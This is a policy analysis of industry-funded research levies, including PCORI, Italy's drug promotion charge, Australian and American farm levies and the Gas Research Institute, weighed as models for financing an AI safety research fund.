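Health economists often measure a treatment's benefit in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as one, and a year in poor health counts as less. Suppose a new drug costs $50,000 more than the old one and gives the average patient one more year at a quality of 0.5. The drug then costs an extra $100,000 per QALY. A health system would pay for it if its threshold were $120,000 per QALY, but not if it were $80,000.

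Congress forbade PCORI to decide which care is cost-effective or recommended by using a threshold of dollars per quality-adjusted life year, or any similar measure that discounts the value of a life because of disability. It also restricted how Medicare could use PCORI's findings to refuse coverage. The Congressional Research Service notes that AHRQ's materials may not contain practice guidelines or recommendations about payment, coverage or treatment.

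PCORI's policy is broader than the ban on thresholds. It doesn't fund cost-effectiveness analysis, citing the limits in the law. Since 2019 its studies have had to consider costs more narrowly, by looking at a treatment's burdens and economic effects for patients and others. A study can report that one drug costs patients $2,000 a year more than another and keeps more of them out of hospital, but it can't calculate whether the improvement is worth the money. Other researchers can use the published results to do that.

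Disability groups make a serious argument for the ban, which is that a threshold based on QALYs would make disabled people's lives look less worth saving. If a year of a disabled person's life counts as 0.6 QALYs, a treatment that extends that person's life by ten years is worth six QALYs, while the same ten years for someone in full health are worth ten. Economists have proposed ways to correct the measure, but doing so involves a moral judgement that Congress had reason to be careful about.

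The health economists Peter Neumann and Milton Weinstein criticised the ban in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2010, arguing that it encouraged the belief that the country could avoid hard choices about what to pay for. Insurers and Medicare still have limited money, and without an explicit measure they make the same choices less openly. On this view, Congress left PCORI able to find out which treatment works better, but not whether it is worth the cost.

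### Whether the limits bought political support

The limits on cost were probably a concession made to get PCORI created. American politicians had already seen a health research agency attacked for angering an industry. In 1994 AHRQ's predecessor published a guideline that found little evidence for surgery in most cases of acute back pain. Some back surgeons campaigned against the agency, and House Republicans tried to abolish it. The agency survived, but it lost roughly a fifth of its budget and stopped writing guidelines.

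In 2009 Congress put $1.1 billion into comparing treatments as part of its response to the recession, and opponents warned that the government would use the results to ration care. A House version of the Affordable Care Act, which was going through Congress at the same time, would have put the research inside an existing federal agency. The Senate version, which became law, created PCORI as a separate corporation with industry representatives on its board. PCORI could not set a dollar value on a year of life, which made it easier to defend against the charge of rationing and easier for drug makers to accept.

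No Republican voted for the law, so the limits may have mattered more to its supporters. Senate Democrats needed all 60 of their votes to overcome a filibuster, a tactic a minority can use to delay or block a bill, so they could not lose even one senator over rationing. The limits also addressed disability groups' objection, which did not depend on anyone's profits.

Congress kept the ban when it renewed PCORI in 2019 with support from both parties. That fits the idea that the ban made the institute acceptable, but the renewal was a small part of a large spending law, so few members can have based their votes mainly on PCORI. Nobody knows whether an institute free to study cost-effectiveness would have passed in 2010 or been abolished by 2015.

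Legislators could make a similar bargain over an AI fund. They might let it test whether a model can help someone build a weapon but forbid it from recommending a delay to the model's release. Developers would find such a fund less threatening, and regulators could still act on its results. But the fund's managers might interpret the restriction broadly to stay out of trouble, and avoid useful studies that the law allowed.

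### Fifteen years of output

By December 2024 PCORI had funded 950 studies, and researchers had finished 584 of them. The largest category was mental and behavioural health, with 271 studies and $1.27 billion in awards. Heart disease came second, with 192 studies and $1 billion. Some studies count in more than one category.

PCORI awarded $2.7 billion from the 2019 to the 2024 financial years. Research received $2.2 billion, and the rest went to research infrastructure, spreading findings, and involving patients and other groups. Yearly awards rose from $209 million to $675 million. They were probably low at the start because the original funding was about to expire and PCORI was reluctant to commit money to long studies.

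The average study takes five years from award to publication, and some take seven. The fracture trial was funded in 2016, and its main results appeared in 2023. Such a delay matters much less for aspirin than it would for an AI model that its developer replaces within months.

GAO collected PCORI's main measures of performance, some of which appear in the table. All the figures are running totals.

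| Measure | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed studies with comparative findings in a journal | 71% | 79% |
| Journal articles with comparative findings | 319 | 652 |
| Citations in reviews that combine earlier studies | 201 | 1,291 |
| Citations in clinical guidelines and similar advice | 59 | 164 |
| Citations in UpToDate, a reference tool for doctors | 56 | 252 |
| Patients reached by completed projects to apply findings | 17,000 | 265,000 |

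The 79% publication rate is well above the usual rate for clinical studies, about 40% of which are never published, according to PCORI. Some of the remaining studies had probably finished too recently to have an article. Articles from 2023 were also cited more than most, with a citation ratio of 1.5, compared with 1.0 for the median paper funded by the National Institutes of Health.

It is harder to tell how much the research has improved health. PCORI's target of more citations each year is easy to meet because it uses a running total, which can only go up. A guideline may also cite a study without changing its advice. The number of patients reached is a more relevant measure, but 265,000 is small in a country of more than 330 million, and reaching patients does not necessarily make them healthier. GAO did not try to estimate whether the benefits exceeded the $2.7 billion.

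These figures show that a fund paid for partly by industry can produce a large body of published research under a board that includes industry members. But working out which studies the board might have chosen without those members would require the proposals that PCORI turned down and some idea of the proposals that researchers never submitted.

### How little the health department passed on

Congress gave AHRQ its share of the fund because doctors don't automatically change what they do when a study appears. Between 2019 and 2024 the agency committed $202 million to spreading and applying research. Yet from 2016 to March 2025 it publicised the findings of only 16 PCORI-funded studies and helped put just one into practice, a review of treatments for urinary incontinence in women.

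The comparison is slightly unfair, because AHRQ's money also supports the use of research from other federal bodies. AHRQ also had reasons for rejecting PCORI's suggestions. Most PCORI projects are single studies, and AHRQ wants evidence from several studies before it asks clinics across the country to change. It thought there was too little evidence to promote health coaches for children with obesity. It turned down a study of treatments for post-traumatic stress disorder because there weren't enough mental health workers to provide them.

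These reasons are sensible in individual cases, but together they suggest that Congress designed the system badly. PCORI mostly produces single studies, but AHRQ, the agency paid to publicise them, mostly wants reviews of many studies. All 16 studies AHRQ publicised were reviews it carried out itself for PCORI. PCORI has partly filled the gap with its own grants, which have supported more than 100 projects to publicise findings and 80 to apply them.

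AHRQ has never evaluated this work as a whole, although it told GAO in 2020 that it planned to. Senior staff left in 2024 and 2025, and in March 2025 the health department announced that it would merge the agency into a new office. In July GAO recommended that the department complete the evaluation, and the department neither agreed nor disagreed. The agency still had its own name in October 2026, when it announced a prize competition for using AI to improve health care (AHRQ 2026).

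The gap between research and use might be narrower for AI safety in one way, since a handful of developers could adopt a new safeguard much faster than thousands of clinics could. But a fund that only published papers could not make an unwilling developer use the safeguard.

### Complaints from researchers and outsiders

GAO looked closely at six PCORI studies and interviewed the researchers on five. All five teams found the reporting rules burdensome. They had to file progress reports every six months, and they received more requests for changes during PCORI's peer review than they expected. PCORI replied that it had simplified the review and made it faster. Researchers on three of the studies also found the requirements useful, for example because they made the final reports easier to read.

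Patients were sometimes hard to recruit, partly because insurance didn't always cover the treatments being compared. PCORI had not usually paid for treatment, reasoning that its studies compare care that insurers already cover and that paying would leave less money for research. In 2021 it began a pilot scheme that has since given 44 studies about $34.3 million towards patients' care. PCORI conceded that it might not be able to afford the most expensive drugs and devices. If so, it will tend to miss some of the comparisons that would save insurers the most money.

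Some of the nine organisations that GAO consulted wanted PCORI to publish shorter summaries and work more closely with the medical societies that write guidelines. PCORI said it already published summaries, spoke at professional meetings and encouraged applicants to look for gaps in existing guidelines. The sample was too small to show how common these complaints are.

In a 2016 paper for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, Ezekiel Emanuel, Topher Spiro and Thomas Huelskoetter made the more fundamental criticism that PCORI was spending too little on direct comparisons of treatments that could change medical practice. PCORI had by then begun to fund larger trials in ordinary clinics, including an $18.2 million comparison of low and high doses of aspirin for heart disease. Still, a board with many interests to satisfy may spread its money widely and avoid the comparisons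 that would hurt one of its members the most.

### Italy's charge on drug promotion

An Italian scheme is closer to the AI proposal in one respect, because its researchers test the products of the companies that pay. A 2003 law requires drug companies to pay 5% of what they spend on promoting medicines to doctors and pharmacists, excluding the salaries of sales staff. A company that spent €20 million on promotion, including €12 million on those salaries, would owe 5% of €8 million, or €400,000.

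The money goes to the Italian Medicines Agency (AIFA), which also approves drugs and negotiates their prices. Half pays for medicines for rare and serious diseases, and the other half pays for independent research, along with drug information and safety monitoring. In the early years the charge raised roughly €40 million a year, so the second half was about €20 million. PCORI now awards more than 30 times that €20 million each year.

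AIFA chose the broad topics and invited public and non-profit institutions to apply. Its research committee screened short proposals, and panels that included foreign experts then judged the full ones. Drug companies had no seats and could not apply. In the first three rounds, from 2005 to 2007, AIFA approved about 150 studies costing nearly €80 million, according to a 2010 account by its research working group.

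A manufacturer would hardly have paid for some of these studies. The ShortHER trial gave about 1,250 women with breast cancer either nine weeks or a full year of trastuzumab, an expensive drug that can damage the heart. If the short course had worked as well, the manufacturer would have lost most of its sales to such patients. The trial did not show that it did, so a year remained the standard treatment, although heart problems were much rarer with the short course. Public money got the question tested, even though the result was fairly good for the manufacturer.

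Another AIFA trial, TOSCA, compared three months of chemotherapy with six in more than 3,700 patients with colon cancer. Researchers combined its data with those of five other trials and found that, for patients at lower risk, three months worked about as well and caused much less nerve damage. As a result, many people have avoided months of treatment.

The scheme's weaknesses are mostly practical. Companies calculate and certify their own promotional spending, and they can reduce what they owe by moving money from conferences to sales staff. Researchers often had to arrange approvals and contracts hospital by hospital, which delayed trials. ShortHER began recruiting in 2007 and did not report its main results until 2018.

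AIFA also invited no proposals between its 2012 call and the next one in 2016. Companies still owed the charge every year, but the law didn't guarantee that the agency would run a competition. A research team can't keep its staff for four years on money that a regulator has collected but not yet offered to anyone.

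## What happens when payers control the money: farm levies in Australia and the United States

Farmers have more say over their research levies than gambling companies or health insurers do. Australian farmers vote on whether to have a levy and how high it should be, and American farmers sit on the boards that spend the money. The research is mostly meant to help the farmers who pay for it, so these levies are a good test of what an AI fund would gain and lose if developers ran it.

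### How Australian farmers vote for a levy

Australia has levies on more than 70 farm, fishery and forestry products, and it generally introduces one only when the industry asks. The official justification is that levies prevent free-riding. About 76% of the farms that grow grain or graze livestock over large areas have sales below A$1 million a year, according to the Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry's *Guide to agricultural levy proposals* (2026). Few of them could pay for a plant-breeding programme alone.

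An industry body designs the levy, consults the people who would pay it and then has to show that most of them agree. For a new levy, the government usually recommends a ballot in which each payer has one vote and a majority is 50% plus one of those who vote. Payers then get at least 30 business days to object. The minister can still refuse the levy. If the minister agrees, the regulation usually takes another six to twelve months.

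In November 2026 owners of grass-fed cattle voted on raising their levy from A$5 to A$6 for each animal sold. Only 54.13% were in favour (Condon, 2026, *Grassfed cattle levy vote gets up*), although the industry body, Cattle Australia, had held meetings across the country for six months. On the same day 61.75% of goat producers rejected a rise in their own levy. The grass-fed cattle levy has about 48,000 payers, but commonly 20% or fewer take part in such votes. If 20% voted and each vote counted equally, about 5,200 people, or 11% of the payers, carried the motion.

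Some of the votes were probably mistakes. *Where to from here for grassfed cattle levy process?* (Condon, 2026) reports that one farmer voted no because he thought the rise would start immediately, and that a large company missed the vote because of problems with its voting papers. The rise would start in July 2028, and only if the bodies that receive the money complete a set of reforms a year earlier. Cattle Australia still has to take the proposal to the minister.

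A vote by payers would work badly for an AI levy. If there are only five to ten frontier developers, as Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate, three to five of them could block the levy, and they would be most likely to do so if they expected the research to hurt them.

### How the government collects and matches the money

An abattoir, selling agent or other collection agent usually deducts the levy from the farmer's sale and passes it to the department. The department pays it to the bodies that spend it and recovers its costs. This is much cheaper than billing every farm.

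In 2023–24 these bodies received just over A$600 million in levies, and the government added A$470 million for research, according to the Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry's *New levies legislation makes obligations clearer* (2024). Levies also pay for marketing, biosecurity and chemical residue testing. Research gets only 92 cents of the A$5 cattle levy, while A$3.66 goes to marketing, 29 cents to residue testing and 13 cents to animal health, according to Nason's *Cattle levy review recommends $1/head increase by 2028* (2026). The proposed A$1 increase would add just 20 cents for research.

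The research money goes to 15 research and development corporations, or RDCs, most of which cover one industry or a group of related ones. The government supports them with matched funding, which is public money added in proportion to what the industry pays. Under the Commonwealth of Australia's *Primary Industries Levies and Charges Disbursement Act 2024* (2024), most RDCs receive the lesser of two amounts each year:

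- half of what they spend on qualifying research
- 0.5% of the average value of the industry's production

Australia's milk production, for example, was worth A$5.90 billion in 2024–25, according to the Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry's *Dairy Produce (Gross Value of Production for 2024-25) Determination 2025* (2025). The cap is 0.5% of the average value over several years, so it would be A$29.5 million if production stayed at that level. The table shows research spending in three hypothetical years, in millions of Australian dollars.

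| Year | Research spending | Half of spending, plus any carry-over | Government pays | Carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 70 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 45 | 28.0 | 28.0 | 0 |

In the second year the RDC spends more than the government will match, so the unmatched A$5.5 million counts towards the following year. An RDC that exceeds the cap every year can never use its carry-over.

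The government matches spending from any source, including voluntary contributions, so a private company can attract public money to a project by helping to pay for it. Since 2012, a subsidiary of Meat & Livestock Australia, the red-meat RDC, has invested more than A$400 million of commercial or other outside money through this arrangement, alongside A$548 million of research levies, according to *Has the $5/hd cattle levy delivered value?* (Nason, 2026). Under the same rule, a rich AI developer could steer an AI fund's public money towards its favourite topics by offering to pay half the cost.

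Because both the levy and the match are tied to production, income can also exceed spending. The grains RDC, whose levy is about 1% of the value of most crops, started 2020–21 with A$165 million in reserves. By July 2025 it expected to have A$688 million, more than two years of its total spending (Alsop 2025, *Budget shows GRDC resources to surpass $1B*). Reserves are useful in a country with severe droughts, but critics of earmarks could fairly ask why growers and taxpayers kept adding about A$300 million a year when the reserves were already so large.

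### How the corporations answer to farmers and the government

Five of the RDCs are government bodies, and the minister appoints their directors after a committee nominates candidates. The other ten are companies owned by their industries. Farmers who pay the levy can generally join the company and vote at its meetings. The companies' boards are supposed to consist of people with relevant expertise, so farmers usually influence the research through votes, consultation and the industry bodies that represent them, rather than by choosing each project in committee.

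Each RDC also signs a funding agreement with the government. The current agreements run from 2025 to 2034 and require the RDCs to consult their industries, work with other sectors and measure results, according to the Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry's *Research and development corporations*. The agreements also restrict political campaigning. The department can ask for an independent review of an RDC's performance at most once every three years.

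Payers have more power over a fund when they can vote on the levy rate. In 2018 Australian wool growers cut their levy from 2% of sales to 1.5%. An outside review had just made 82 recommendations for improving the wool RDC, and growers were angry that its chairman had watched a focus group of farmers from behind a one-way mirror. A fund that can lose a quarter of its levy income in one vote has a strong reason to keep its payers happy, which is good if the research is meant to benefit them.

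### The Productivity Commission's objections

The Productivity Commission, the Australian government's independent economic adviser, reviewed the whole system in 2011. *Rural research and development corporations* (2011) recommended keeping the RDCs because industry involvement helped avoid research of little practical value and got results into use faster. But the Commission thought taxpayers were paying too much for research that farmers had good financial reasons to fund themselves. It also found that the RDCs served broader rural needs poorly, and that the matching rules gave farmers no incentive to increase their contributions over time.

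The commission proposed halving the cap over ten years and adding 20 cents for every dollar the industry contributed above the new cap. Under the existing rules, an industry with A$6 billion of production that contributed A$40 million could receive A$30 million from the government. Under the commission's plan, it would eventually receive A$20 million, made up of A$15 million plus 20% of the remaining A$25 million. Taxpayers would save A$10 million, but the government would add 20 cents to each extra dollar from farmers, instead of nothing.

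The commission wanted to spend some of the savings on a new, government-funded corporation, Rural Research Australia, for research whose benefits went well beyond one industry. The existing RDCs could then concentrate on their own farmers.

The RDCs' council, the CRRDC, rejected the lower cap, arguing that it contradicted the commission's finding that the model was sound. The government kept the existing cap. According to Beef Central, the government thought smaller contributions would reduce total research and might endanger the partnership with industry. Nobody knows whether farmers would have made up the difference, because the cut never happened. The government also did not set up Rural Research Australia.

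From January 2025, five Acts replaced more than 50 pieces of Australian levy legislation, which had built up piecemeal over 30 years and governed over 110 levies and charges. The new laws made the system easier to understand and the RDCs' funding more certain, but they kept the main features, including the 0.5% cap.

### American checkoffs

Americans call a national farm levy a checkoff. In 2016 the country's 22 checkoffs raised more than $885 million in total, according to GAO's *Agricultural Promotion Programs* (2017). A checkoff is usually charged per animal, or on the weight or price of the produce.

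| Product | Charge on the farmer |
|---|---|
| Beef | $1 for each animal, every time somebody sells it |
| Pork | 35 cents for every $100 of sales |
| Milk | 15 cents for every 100 pounds |
| Soybeans | 0.5% of the sale price |

The beef charge is $1 per sale, so the owners of a calf sold three times before slaughter pay $3 in total. The charge has been $1 since the 1980s and has lost well over half its value to inflation, whereas the soybean charge rises with prices.

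Producer groups nominate the members of each board, and the Secretary of Agriculture appoints them. The department's Agricultural Marketing Service reviews the boards' budgets, contracts and advertisements, and the boards reimburse the service for its costs. Unlike the Australian government, the US government does not match the levy money.

Most of the livestock and dairy money goes to promotion. State beef councils can keep half of each dollar, and in recent years the national beef board has spent roughly a fifth of its programme budget on research, some of it on nutrition and food safety. The soybean board spends a much larger share on growing better crops. Farmers may have good reason to choose promotion, since an advertisement can raise sales this year while a new breeding line may take a decade. Several checkoff laws have "research and promotion" in their titles, but that phrase is a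 poor guide to how much research a programme pays for.

American farmers also have less control over their levies than the existence of the boards suggests. In 2000 pork producers voted by 15,951 to 14,396 to end their checkoff. The outgoing Secretary of Agriculture announced that it would close, but the next secretary kept it open to settle a lawsuit by its supporters. The department argued that the vote was not binding because the petition for it had too few valid signatures. The settlement did require the National Pork Board to separate from the industry's lobbying group.

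### Misconduct and the fight over reform

The most persistent complaint about checkoffs is that they help support lobbying groups. The law forbids boards from spending the money to influence policy. But the National Cattlemen's Beef Association, which lobbies for the industry, is also the beef programme's largest contractor, so the programme helps pay for the association's staff and offices. After outside accountants reviewed its books in 2010, the association repaid about $217,000 it had wrongly charged to the checkoff.

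The pork programme had a similar dispute. In 2006 the National Pork Board agreed to buy the slogan "Pork. The Other White Meat" from the National Pork Producers Council, the industry's lobbying group, for about $35 million over 20 years. The board replaced the slogan in 2011 but kept paying for it. In 2018 a federal judge ruled that the Department of Agriculture had acted arbitrarily in approving the continued payments.

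Emails that became public in 2015 showed that staff at the American Egg Board had tried to keep an egg-free mayonnaise out of shops. The US Department of Agriculture investigated and found that some of this went beyond what the law allowed. At the Oklahoma Beef Council, an accounts manager stole about $2.6 million over seven years before anyone noticed.

We can't tell from such cases how common misconduct is. GAO found in 2017 that the Agricultural Marketing Service had improved its oversight since the department's inspector general criticised it in 2012. But the service's staff did not consistently review subcontracts, which made it harder to know where all the money went.

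The Opportunities for Fairness in Farming Act, or OFF Act, would stop boards from contracting with organisations that lobby, except universities. It would also require boards to publish their budgets and spending and undergo regular audits. Senators Mike Lee, a conservative Republican, and Cory Booker, a liberal Democrat, introduced the first version in 2017. The Senate rejected a similar amendment by 57 votes to 38 in 2018, and supporters have reintroduced the bill in later Congresses.

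The beef and pork associations reply that the law already bans lobbying with checkoff money and that the department checks their invoices. They say the bill would prevent boards from hiring the organisations that know the industry best. They also say that the bill's keenest supporters include animal welfare groups, some of which would like people to eat less meat. Even if so, that isn't an argument against publishing the accounts. The point about expertise is stronger, and it would apply to an AI fund too, since the organisations that understand frontier models best include the developers and their trade bodies.

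The US Supreme Court has ruled on whether farmers can be made to pay for advertising they disagree with, but not on whether the money is well spent.

### Estimates of what farmers get back

There are many estimates of the benefits per dollar of farm levies, and nearly all are high. The website growAG, which promotes Australian agricultural innovation, advertises a return to farmers of almost A$8 over ten years for every dollar of agricultural research. That figure covers agricultural research in general, including research that levies did not fund.

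Harry Kaiser, an economist at Cornell University, studied the American beef checkoff for the board that runs it. He used data on prices, incomes, competing meats and marketing to estimate how each affected demand for beef, then simulated demand without the board's spending. In a 2014 report, he concluded that without that spending Americans would have bought 11.3% less beef between 2006 and 2013, and that each dollar spent had brought producers and importers about $11.20.

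This method is reasonable, but the result depends on how well the model separates the effect of marketing from everything else that changed at the same time. The board spent about $40 million a year, so the estimated benefit was about $450 million, or less than 1% of what American farmers earned from cattle. Because that share is so small, a modest error in the model could greatly change the estimated return.

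GAO reviewed evaluations of eight checkoffs, which reported average returns of $2.14 to $17.40 per dollar. It warned that evaluations could overstate the benefits when they left out the promotion of competing products. If beef advertising mainly persuades people to eat less pork, and pork advertising does the reverse, both programmes can appear profitable while farmers as a whole gain little. Congress requires independent evaluations of most checkoffs every five years, but the boards hire and pay the evaluators.

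*Re-examining the Reported Rates of Return to Food and Agricultural Research and Development* (Hurley, Rao and Pardey, 2014) collected evaluations from 372 studies published between 1958 and 2011. Most of the research evaluated was public, and farm levies paid for only some of it. The studies usually reported an internal rate of return, the interest rate at which a project's benefits would exactly repay its cost. This measure implicitly assumes that people can reinvest the benefits at the same rate, which is very unlikely when the rate is high.

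For example, a $1 million project that earns farmers $400,000 a year for 30 years has an internal rate of return of almost 40%. One million dollars growing at that rate for 30 years would become about $24 billion. But if farmers reinvest each year's benefit at 5%, they end up with about $26.6 million, as if the original $1 million had grown at 11.6% a year. When Hurley, Rao and Pardey recalculated the published estimates with more realistic assumptions, the median return fell from 39% to 9.8% a year, which is still a good return.

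The choice of projects can also inflate the average return. If ten projects cost $1 million each, two of them return $20 million each and the rest return nothing, a study of only the two successes will report a return of $20 per dollar, when the programme as a whole returned $4 per dollar. Evaluators can avoid this by picking projects at random, as Australian RDCs have often done. The Productivity Commission still wanted the RDCs' evaluations to be more robust and transparent.

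Even with a random sample, calculating a levy's return requires a good estimate of what would have happened without it. Suppose a levy spends $10 million on a wheat variety that earns growers an extra $10 million a year for 25 years. The simple return is $25 per dollar spent. But if another breeder would have released an equally good variety five years later, the levy only brought the benefit forward by five years, and the return is $5 per dollar.

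The 2026 review of the Australian cattle levy acknowledged this difficulty. The value of cattle production had more than doubled since 2009, from A$7.5 billion to A$17.7 billion. The review attributed this growth partly to the levy, but also to weather, exchange rates, trade agreements, world demand and private investment. It judged the levy worthwhile overall but called for better evidence for several of its programmes.

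On this evidence, levy-funded farm research probably pays for itself, often several times over. It would be rash to expect the same return from AI safety research, because a disaster that a safer model prevented can't be observed, let alone measured like an extra tonne of wheat.

### Research that protects the public

Farmers' control seems to help put research into practice. Farmers have already told the RDCs what they need, and the RDCs' research budgets also cover advice on how to use the results. Under the American health insurer fee, by contrast, the agency responsible for spreading the findings rejected most of what PCORI offered it. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of farmers' control, because it is easier to persuade farmers to adopt something that raises yields than to persuade doctors to stop using a treatment.

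Levy payers will also fund research on harm to the public when the harm threatens their sales. American ranchers have paid for research on keeping dangerous *E. coli* bacteria out of beef, because an outbreak frightens customers away from every producer's beef. Meat & Livestock Australia helped fund work on a seaweed feed additive that greatly reduces the methane cattle produce. If the additive proves practical, farmers can cut emissions without selling fewer cattle.

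It is much harder to find levy-funded research that would most likely recommend eating less meat or grazing fewer animals. Australian law discourages such research. Levy-funded research must benefit the industry, and research that receives matched funding must benefit both the industry and the Australian community generally. A study that would help the public but harm the industry therefore has trouble qualifying for either. An RDC could argue that the industry benefits in the long run from knowing the truth, but it would have to persuade its levy payers of that too.

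When payers do fund research on a sensitive subject, people will reasonably wonder about the choice of question. The beef checkoff helped pay for *Environmental footprints of beef cattle production in the United States* (2019), in which Rotz and colleagues estimated that beef cattle caused 3.3% of American greenhouse gas emissions. The estimate may well be right, but an industry under criticism benefits more from an estimate of its share of national emissions than from a comparison of beef with beans.

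The dairy checkoff went further, and its case shows how research and promotion can conflict when the same board pays for both. It supported research suggesting that dairy products helped people lose weight, then ran an advertising campaign based on the idea. In 2007, after the Federal Trade Commission looked into the claims, the dairy groups agreed to drop them until there was better evidence.

The best numerical evidence comes from *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles* (Lesser et al., 2007), which examined 206 articles on the health effects of milk, fruit juice and soft drinks. None of the experiments funded entirely by industry reached an unfavourable conclusion, compared with 37% of those with no industry funding. Across all types of article, the odds of a favourable rather than unfavourable conclusion were almost eight times as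 high with full industry funding as with none. That estimate is imprecise, with a range from just over one to about 46, and the industry money included companies' own grants as well as levies. The study also can't separate biased research from a habit of funding only promising topics, either of which would be a serious problem for research on dangerous AI models.

The Productivity Commission's plan could be adapted to keep the advantages of payer control without relying on it for all research. Developers could help to run one fund for tools they all want, such as better ways to make models follow instructions, while a separate body with no developers on its board studied dangers they might prefer to ignore. The second body would be difficult to sustain. Australia's RDC for land and water research depended on public money and had no levy payers to defend it. The government abolished it in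 2009, while the RDCs that had farmers to defend them survived.

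## What competition does to a levy: the Gas Research Institute

The Gas Research Institute (GRI) did have payers to defend it. American pipeline companies praised its research, and for fifteen years they collected a surcharge from their customers to pay for it. Then competition forced pipelines to cut their prices, and some said the surcharge was coming out of their own profits. Companies began to leave GRI, and the surcharge ended in 2004, although much of the industry still wanted the research.

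### A research fund for a gas shortage

In the late 1960s American demand for gas began to outrun supply, and during the 1970s pipelines had to cut back deliveries. Gas companies already did some research, individually and through their trade body, the American Gas Association. The federal regulator wanted a larger and better coordinated effort, and it found it hard to judge research projects one at a time when pipelines asked to add the cost to their rates. So it offered to approve a joint research organisation's whole programme in advance, and the industry set up the Gas Research Institute (GRI) in 1976, according to FERC's *Research, Development, and Demonstration Funding* (1997). FERC, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, took over the regulation of interstate pipelines in 1977.

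GRI planned the research and paid laboratories, universities and others to do it. By March 1979 it had 190 members, including 28 interstate pipelines and 136 local distribution companies, which deliver gas to homes. Its board included industrial customers and members of the public as well as gas industry representatives.

Every year GRI sent FERC its budget and a five-year plan. If FERC approved them, every member pipeline could add the same surcharge to its rates without applying separately. Colorado's utility regulator objected that GRI was not a gas company, and that consumers should not have to pay for research on products such as furnaces and solar heating. In *Public Utilities Commission of the State of Colorado v. FERC*, Judge Van Pelt (1981) upheld the arrangement, partly because research that saved gas would help the customers paying for it. At the time, the surcharge cost a typical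 household about 60 cents a year.

By 1992 the surcharge had risen to 1.51 cents per thousand cubic feet and supported a budget of $200 million (Crow 1992, *Watching Washington Funding for Gas Research*). At that rate, raising $200 million would take a surcharge on about 13.2 trillion cubic feet of gas. A household that burned 125,000 cubic feet a year would have paid $1.89, usually without knowing it, because the surcharge was part of what its local company paid for gas. A pipeline that carried 500 billion cubic feet would have collected $7.55 million.

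FERC's chief accountant told pipelines to record the surcharge as revenue and to record a debt to GRI (Drennan 1979). The two amounts matched while FERC set the price of gas and customers had little choice of supplier. But each pipeline owed a fixed share of GRI's budget even if it failed to collect the money.

### How the surcharge became a cost to pipelines

Pipelines traditionally bought gas from producers and resold it. From 1985 FERC required them to carry gas for other companies, and in 1992 it stopped them from selling gas and transport as a package, according to a presentation published by NARUC, the association of state utility regulators. Large customers could then buy gas directly from producers and look for the cheapest way to move it. FERC still set a maximum rate for transport, but a pipeline often had to charge less to keep a customer.

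Suppose a pipeline's maximum rate is 40 cents per unit, plus the surcharge of 1.51 cents. A factory can switch to oil or another pipeline if it has to pay more than 38 cents. The pipeline agrees to 38 cents but still owes GRI 1.51 cents, so it keeps 36.49 cents. The surcharge is tiny compared with the price of the gas, but it takes about 4% of what the pipeline earns from carrying it.

Some competitors did not have to pay the surcharge. FERC's authority covered interstate pipelines, so a pipeline that stayed inside Texas could leave out the surcharge and offer a lower price. In 1991 FERC let United Gas Pipe Line drop the surcharge to meet this kind of competition. ANR Pipeline asked to do the same in February 1992, saying that it applauded GRI's research but that its shareholders were now paying for it.

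FERC could not easily refuse, because membership of GRI was voluntary. A member pipeline's customers had to pay the surcharge, but the pipeline itself could resign. Each resignation also raised the cost of membership for the remaining pipelines if GRI was to keep its budget. The table shows the effect on a pipeline that carries 500 million units a year, assuming GRI still needs $200 million.

| Share of gas that leaves the scheme | Surcharge needed, in cents per unit | Remaining pipeline's yearly bill |
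|---|---|---|
| None | 1.51 | $7.55 million |
| 10% | 1.68 | $8.39 million |
| 25% | 2.01 | $10.07 million |
| 50% | 3.02 | $15.10 million |

A pipeline that could barely afford to stay at 1.51 cents would probably leave at 2 cents, which would raise the surcharge again. GRI could have stopped this cycle by cutting its budget, but then it would have lost the research.

The pipeline companies had other complaints besides competition. Ronald Kuehn, who chaired their trade association, told reporters that some of them doubted whether GRI spent its money efficiently. Crow added that some may have resented GRI's growing work on gas production, since producers now held a third of the seats on its board.

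### Letting pipelines discount the surcharge

GRI and FERC tried to keep the remaining pipelines by changing who bore the cost. From 1993, a pipeline that gave a discount could take it out of the surcharge first, and had to pay GRI only what it collected. The D.C. Circuit's *Public Utilities Commission of the State of California v. FERC* (1994) gives an example in which the price is $1.00 before a 5-cent surcharge. GRI received 5 cents if the customer paid $1.05, 3 cents if the customer paid $1.03, and nothing if the customer paid 99 cents.

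GRI expected to lose $43 million a year to these discounts. To recover the money, it added a second surcharge to the fixed fees that customers pay to reserve space in a pipeline. These customers are often local distribution companies, which must have gas available on the coldest days. The reservation surcharge was meant to raise a quarter of the budget in 1993 and about half in 1994 and 1995.

If GRI needed $200 million and discounts removed $43 million, everyone else had to pay about 27% more to make up the difference. The burden fell mostly on captive customers, who could not demand a discount because they had no other supplier. A study by the Philadelphia Electric Company predicted that homes and small businesses would pay 85% of GRI's budget. FERC rejected that estimate because the study assumed that industrial customers would pay none of the reservation surcharge. But FERC accepted that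 some of the cost would shift and approved a lower, simpler surcharge for small customers.

State agencies from California and Ohio sued on behalf of residential customers. They argued that nobody had proved that shareholders were paying the surcharge, or that many more pipelines would resign. The court replied that it made little difference who really paid if the pipelines were about to leave. Two had already resigned, and others had made their membership conditional on the new scheme. Because of "the loaded gun the pipelines were pointing at GRI", the court thought FERC had little choice.

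The redesign protected GRI's income for a while. Its funds peaked at more than $212 million in 1994, according to its successor, GTI (2018). A FERC notice shows that GRI asked to collect $191.7 million through pipeline rates for 1995. But pipelines kept discounting, and another one, Koch Gateway, wanted to resign. By 1997 GRI said that voluntary funding could not last.

### The charge that no interstate pipeline could avoid

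*FERC asked to solve GRI funding woes* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1997) reports that the American Gas Association told a FERC hearing in March 1997 that half measures had failed. The association wanted either a compulsory surcharge with no discounts or a fully voluntary subscription. William Hogan, a professor on GRI's board, warned that free-riding would make voluntary contributions dry up.

FERC agreed, and a month later it proposed dividing the research in two. A "core" programme would cover work that benefited gas consumers broadly, such as safety, environmental and basic research. GRI had identified about $90 million of such projects. Every interstate pipeline, whether or not it belonged to GRI, would have to collect a surcharge for them and could not discount it. Companies would pay voluntarily for the remaining $45 million to $70 million of research, which mainly helped particular parts of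 the industry.

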